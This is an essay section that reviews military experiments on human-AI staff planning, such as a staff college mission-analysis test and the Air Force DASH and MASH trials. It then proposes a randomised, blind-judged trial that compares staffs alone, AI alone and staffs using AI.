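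### What military experiments have measured

No published military planning experiment appears to score people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same problems. Military work is a small part of the research on human-AI teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews 54 experiments, of which seven concerned aviation, the military or space, and ten concerned games. Wilcox and Metcalf call generative AI's effect on human decisions in Army planning "unexplored". Kase and colleagues argued in 2022 that well-designed interfaces would let soldiers and AI decide faster and better together, but they were proposing research and had not tested the claim.

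The closest experiment on staff planning took place at the US Army's staff college. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how 14 students did a mission analysis by hand while two others built AI agents to do the same job. The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours in total. The pair took about two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of roughly four person-hours.

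The article rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The scale measures resemblance to the human briefing, which counts as 100 percent by definition, so a better AI briefing could not have scored above it, even though the article describes the AI's mission statement as clearer. The article does not say that the judges were unaware of which briefing was which. Because the agents wrote nearly everything, the test came closer to showing AI working alone than a staff working with AI.

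Other military trials have examined parts of this question. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that in DASH-1 the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. These counts do not show whether the teams chose better solutions. The Air Force was still analysing its larger MASH trial in July 2026, and the early claims reported in Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (2026) concern speed and the number of options. The West Point study measured how cadets responded to advice, not whether they and the AI together outperformed either alone.

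Reports from units and colleges have even weaker designs. Officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute that they produced three complete orders with AI at a training centre, each in about 23 hours. No similar brigade planned the same missions without AI, so nobody knows whether AI saved time or improved the orders. The Marine Corps college relied on surveys and records of how often students used the tool. Chapa and Cantu say the college did not judge success by the quality of the plans.

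### A fair trial for a headquarters

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* recommends randomised tests that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In it, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. A military headquarters or staff college could run such a test with student staffs. The Marine Corps college held five planning exercises in a single academic year, so the planning problems and participants already exist.

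Suppose 12 staffs of similar size and experience take part. Each plans two invented missions like Kelm, one with AI and one without. Organisers decide at random which staffs start with AI and which mission each staff plans with it, so that nobody mistakes the effect of practice or an easier mission for a benefit of the software. The missions must be new, because a model's training data may include accounts of an old one.

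The same AI then plans both missions alone. It gets the same documents, follows instructions that the organisers wrote beforehand, and receives no corrections. It should plan each mission several times, since its answers vary. Even a headquarters that would never let AI command needs this part of the trial to tell whether its officers are improving the AI's plans or making them worse.

Judges should not know who made a plan. An editor can put every plan into the same template, with maps in the same style, and remove phrases that give the source away. Afterwards the judges guess which plans involved AI. If they guess much better than chance, the editing has not hidden the source, and their scores may reflect what they think of AI. Several judges should score each plan separately against a list agreed in advance, because the planners who graded MA-Bench often disagreed. An experienced team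 playing the enemy can then wargame each plan, again without knowing its source.

There is no answer key for a whole plan, so the organisers should include some questions with known answers. They might decide beforehand that the bridge will hold an empty truck but not a loaded one, that one company's report on its trucks is wrong, and that the fighters have moved. Every staff writes down its first answers. Staffs with AI then see the AI's answers and give their final ones. The organisers can count how often each of these staffs overruled the AI and how many of those overrides were correct. A staff with 12 correct overrides and 20 mistaken ones would have done better on those questions by accepting the AI's answers.

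If the organisers plant a flaw in the documents, such as an out-of-date inspection report, it can mislead both people and AI. Altering the AI's output handicaps the staffs that use it but not the AI working alone, so altered output belongs in separate runs that test only how well staffs catch errors. Some of those runs should also include correct advice that looks wrong.

The trial should record three kinds of result:

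| Result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quality | Judges' scores, wargame results, correct answers, flaws caught and good advice rejected |
| Time | Hours until the order is ready, and total person-hours, including preparing data for the AI |
| Workload | Ratings by each officer during and after planning, and hours of sleep |

A test should count preparation, because the best tool in DASH-3 depended on it. It should also measure workload, because a staff that produces an equally good plan and gets four more hours of sleep has gained something that the quality score doesn't measure.

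In half the runs, the organisers should cut communications without warning partway through. A staff working by hand would lose new reports from its units, while a staff using AI might also lose the model, its notes and the draft plan. If the AI working alone depends on a distant server, it may produce nothing, and its score should include that failure. The organisers should report results with and without the cut separately, because an average would not show that a tool is excellent until the network fails.

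Twelve staffs is close to the minimum. Organisers could adjust the scores for each mission's difficulty and count how many staffs did better with AI. If the software made no difference, at least five of six staffs would still do better with it by luck about 11 percent of the time, but at least 10 of 12 would do so only about 2 percent of the time. Twelve staffs of 14 people planning for two days would use 336 person-days, which is a lot of time for an experiment but not for an exercise that the students would have done anyway.

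The test for synergy should compare the team with whichever partner did better across all the missions. Picking the better partner separately for each mission would be unfair to the team, because nobody could have known in advance whose plan to use. For example, if people and AI each produce a workable plan half the time, and their successes are independent, at least one of them will have a workable plan 75 percent of the time.

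Before the trial, the headquarters should write down what it will do for each task under each possible result. If AI alone makes the best timetables and the staff's corrections make them worse, officers should stop correcting them routinely and check a sample instead. If the staff and the AI together write a better mission analysis than either does alone, they should keep writing it together. If the tool saves no time and improves nothing, the headquarters should stop using it for that task and repeat the trial when a new model arrives.
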